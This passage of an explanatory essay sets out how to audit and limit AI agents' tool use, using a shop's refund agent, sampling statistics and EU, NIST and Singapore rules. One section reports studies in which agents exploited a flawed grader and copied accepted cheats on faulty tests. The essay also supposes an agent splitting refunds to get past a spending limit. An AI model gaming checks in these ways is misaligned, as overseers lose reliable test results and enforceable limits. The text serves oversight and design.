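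Ibrahim and Li add that an agent should have its own identity and never act under the user's. If the agent logs in as the owner, no one can tell from the payment company's records which of them paid a refund.

The stated purpose is only the agent's claim, much like an officer's account of why he fired a Taser, so the reviewer should check a purpose such as "refund for a broken mug" against the order and the customer's email. The log will also contain customers' details, so it needs restricted access and a deletion date.

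### What a clean sample proves

Nobody can read every call a busy agent makes, so reviewers have to draw a random sample. If a share p of all calls falls outside the purpose, the chance that n randomly chosen calls include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

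The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A sample of 300 clean calls therefore rules out rates above about 1 percent. A company whose agents make 50,000 calls a day could still have up to about 500 bad calls daily.

| Clean calls in the sample | Highest plausible rate | Violations a day that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

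Even a rate of 0.1 percent means 50 violations a day, and a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 74 percent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every violation. If the reviewer catches only half of them, 300 clean calls can rule out only rates above 2 percent, rather than 1 percent. A company can test its reviewers by adding known violations to the sample. An AI model could sort the calls first, but people should check some of the calls it passes as well as those it flags.

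Reviewers should also sample whole tasks, because individually permitted calls can add up to misuse. For example, the refund agent might look up one customer's order and describe it to another customer.

Small changes in the share are hard to interpret. Suppose 3 of 300 calls fall outside the purpose one month and 9 of 300 the next. If the true rate had not changed, at least 9 of the 12 violations would still fall in the second month about 7 percent of the time. The owner will learn more from reading the nine calls than from analyzing the percentage. If seven of them are the same new use, the agent has probably started using the tool that way regularly.

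The kitchen shop pays about ten refunds a day, so collecting 300 would take a month. Its owner can read every refund instead of relying on statistics.

### Review every severe action

Random sampling works well for catching frequent, minor lapses, but it will almost certainly miss a single disastrous call. If one of a day's 50,000 calls moves the company's balance to a stranger's account, a sample of 300 has a 0.6 percent chance of including it.

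The company should therefore sort calls by the worst effect they could have before it samples them. A person should review every payment to a new account, every bulk deletion and every change to the agent's own permissions, and should do so before the call runs if its effect can't be undone. Software can identify these calls by the tool and the amount. It would probably miss a harmful message like the false murder tip from Anthropic's test, so calls that send text to outsiders need a much larger sample than lookups do.

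The owner should also review refused tool calls, since they show what the agent tried to do. Ten attempts to open the same forbidden folder may mean that the agent needs it for a legitimate reason or that someone has planted an instruction to open it.

### Remove or approve each new use

Suppose the review finds that the refund agent has been opening a courier's website to check whether parcels arrived. The owner never listed that use, but it helps catch false claims. The owner can approve it by giving the agent a read-only tracking tool, adding a sentence to the stated purpose and setting an expiry date. If the owner does not want it, the software should block the courier's site. Doing neither is the worst choice, because the unlisted use becomes normal and later reviewers will count it as approved.

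Approval of new wording should apply only to future calls, so past calls keep the classification they had under the old wording. Reviewers should also look for permissions the agent has stopped using, and the owner should remove them.

Some changes should reopen the authorization without waiting for the next review.

| Event | Why the old approval no longer fits | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | It may be dangerous together with a tool the agent already has | The worst effect of the tools combined |
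| A new model | The clean calls in the log came from a different model | Past requests and known attacks, rerun with no live tools |
| Wider credentials | The worst possible mistake has grown | Whether a narrower credential would do |
| A new group of users | They ask for different things, and some may be hostile | The stated purpose, the limits, and whose request counts |
| A repeated exception | Practice has moved ahead of the rule | Whether to approve the use or block it |

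For instance, if the shop starts selling to restaurants, a normal refund might be $900, and a $100 limit would send every such refund to the owner. After a new model arrives, the sample count must restart from zero, because 300 clean calls by the old model are no evidence about the new one. Until the owner finishes checking, the agent can keep working with the old model, tools and limits.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

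Sampling once a day works if misuse builds up slowly, but misuse may spread faster among agents that read one another's work. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents that worked together on 71 open problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

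*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, usually by returning the expected wrong answer.

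Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of teammates' code, where software marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The 94 percent figure comes from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, in live teams where chance decided who saw a cheat. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would widen the gap. A later experiment was a fairer comparison because Vaid chose what each agent saw. Seeing one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent in gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That result may not hold for other Claude models, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude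 Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, with no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 percent to 30 percent in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. But when the networks moved to another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

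Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. In another, telling agents that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid suggests that agents copy a cheat because an "accepted" label acts as permission and because the cheat itself shows agents how to cheat. Rejection withdraws the permission but leaves the method in the file, and in these experiments every honest attempt had failed the test.

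Warnings worked well if they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82 percent copied a cheat that the system had already accepted. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. Among agents who went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had not. When a new agent took over with only the old agent's notes, 39 percent cheated if the old agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if it had not.

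### How far the cheating results apply to tools

The experiments resemble tool misuse in that Vaid's agents could cheat without going beyond their permission to write and submit code. A check on which tools they used would have found nothing wrong.

Vaid's experiments also made cheating unusually tempting because honest work could not pass, whereas the refund agent can handle most requests honestly. The closest match in the shop is a request the agent cannot finish by itself, such as a large refund that has to wait for the owner. If one copy of the agent gets the refund through by splitting it, and the shared record is marked "paid," other copies may do the same, though nobody has shown that they would. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, and no software outside the model enforced the rule. In the shop, the authorization's per-order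 limit would block the split refund no matter how many copies tried it.

The results still justify some simple precautions. The reviewers' log, which includes refused calls, should be separate from any memory the agents share, so that agents don't learn blocked tricks from it. Without access to the log, however, agents may repeat honest mistakes, and Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats stops the spread. The system should mark work as accepted only after a check that the agents cannot see. Agents should begin each new job in a new session. Because a trick can spread in 27 minutes, software should monitor continuously for sudden changes, such as many copies making the same unusual call.

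### The European Union's rules on purpose

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, ties legal duties to an AI system's purpose. The European Commission says the Act's rules for AI systems and models cover agents, although agents are not a separate category under the Act.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's **intended purpose** as the use its provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider is normally the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The page defines **reasonably foreseeable misuse** as use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. This could include an agent obeying instructions that another company's agent planted.

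A system's purpose helps determine whether it counts as high-risk, which brings the heaviest duties. Listed areas include employment, education and law enforcement. General-purpose agents are hard to classify because their purpose can be hard to discern, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would resolve many of these cases by including high-risk uses in the system's purpose if a company presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes them. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), the draft also treats linked systems as one when each one's output influences decisions, so a company could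 not avoid high-risk classification by splitting the job among several agents.

California's AB 481 forbids unlisted uses, whereas under the EU draft a vague description does not rule them out and makes the seller responsible for them. The draft is not binding, and the Commission has not adopted a final version.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a business that changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the kitchen shop operated in the EU and its owner told the refund agent to rank the job applications that arrive in the same inbox, the shop would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would have to help the shop meet its new duties by sharing documents, known failures and access for testing. The shop would have no right to that help if the original provider had clearly said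 that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

This rule applies only to changes into a high-risk use. An agent that drifts from paying refunds to offering vouchers has also changed its purpose, but the Act imposes no new provider duties for that change, so the owner's authorization has to cover it.

The rule is also not yet in effect. A July 2026 amendment postponed most duties for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems used in the listed areas, and from August 2, 2028, to those built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the delay covers the duties of deployers, the organizations that use high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists these duties: deployers must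 follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, suspend it if it may present a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

By early December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October, these parts applied:

- bans on certain practices, since February 2025, with further bans since December 2, 2026;
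- duties for developers of general-purpose models, since August 2025;
- most other rules, including those on transparency, since August 2, 2026.

For the refund agent, the transparency rules matter most, because customers have to know they are dealing with an AI system. The shop also has to help its staff understand the AI they use, though the amendment softened this duty. None of this requires the shop to log the agent's calls or restrict it to refunds.

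### Guidance from NIST and Singapore

In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents, but it may also apply to those that deploy them. Its ten practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They include checking that the monitors work, strengthening containment before an agent resumes, and notifying the people affected and the government.

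The guidance covers incidents, which it defines narrowly as cases where an agent takes significant actions that breach the operator's limits or oversight without being told to by the operator or an attacker. This excludes cases where an agent follows text planted by an attacker or where its owner has gradually widened its job. A company that logged only these incidents would miss much of the drift in its agents' work.

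NIST's work on permissions is at an earlier stage. Its cybersecurity center has released a concept paper on identity and authorization for agents, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Two posts on NIST's blog followed. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, argued that agents need a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, discussed how to design systems that manage those identities.

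Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a broader document, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026. It is voluntary too, but it is addressed to ordinary businesses and covers what to do before anything goes wrong. It recommends that they choose suitable uses, limit the agent's access to tools and data, define when a person must give approval, test and monitor the agent, and inform and train its users.

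Singapore's framework would be more useful to a shop owner when writing an authorization, and the American practices would be more useful after an agent has broken one. With either, the owner still has to set a numerical target for the share of tool calls outside the approved purpose.

### Who answers for a lapse

The threat of dismissal or damages may deter a police officer from misusing a tool, but an agent has no job or savings to lose. Its developer can retrain it, but retraining compensates nobody and gives the firm that used the agent no reason to take more care. The duty to keep an agent's tools to their approved purpose therefore has to fall on the people and firms that deploy it.

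Surapani and colleagues place operational responsibility with the deployer because the deployer chooses the model and tools, sets the policy and supplies the credentials. In the shop, only the owner could have limited what the payment login could do or noticed that refunds had doubled.

Deployers should not bear every loss, because a small business cannot inspect a model. A developer that hides a known failure should bear the resulting loss, and so should a vendor whose gateway fails to enforce the spending limit it was sold to enforce. Otherwise the firms best able to fix such faults would have little reason to do so. Within a company, responsibility should rest with whoever approved the authorization and was supposed to review it. It should not fall on an employee who clicked "allow" on the twentieth prompt of the day, because the company chose to send that many prompts.

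A city is a better model for a deployer than a police officer is, because a city has no qualified immunity and can be liable for its own customs. Firms that deploy agents should not get immunity just because no earlier case covers what an agent did, since agents constantly do things without precedent. The idea of custom also applies to firms. If a log shows that an agent split refunds every week for three months and nobody acted, splitting refunds had become the firm's practice, whatever its written authorization said.
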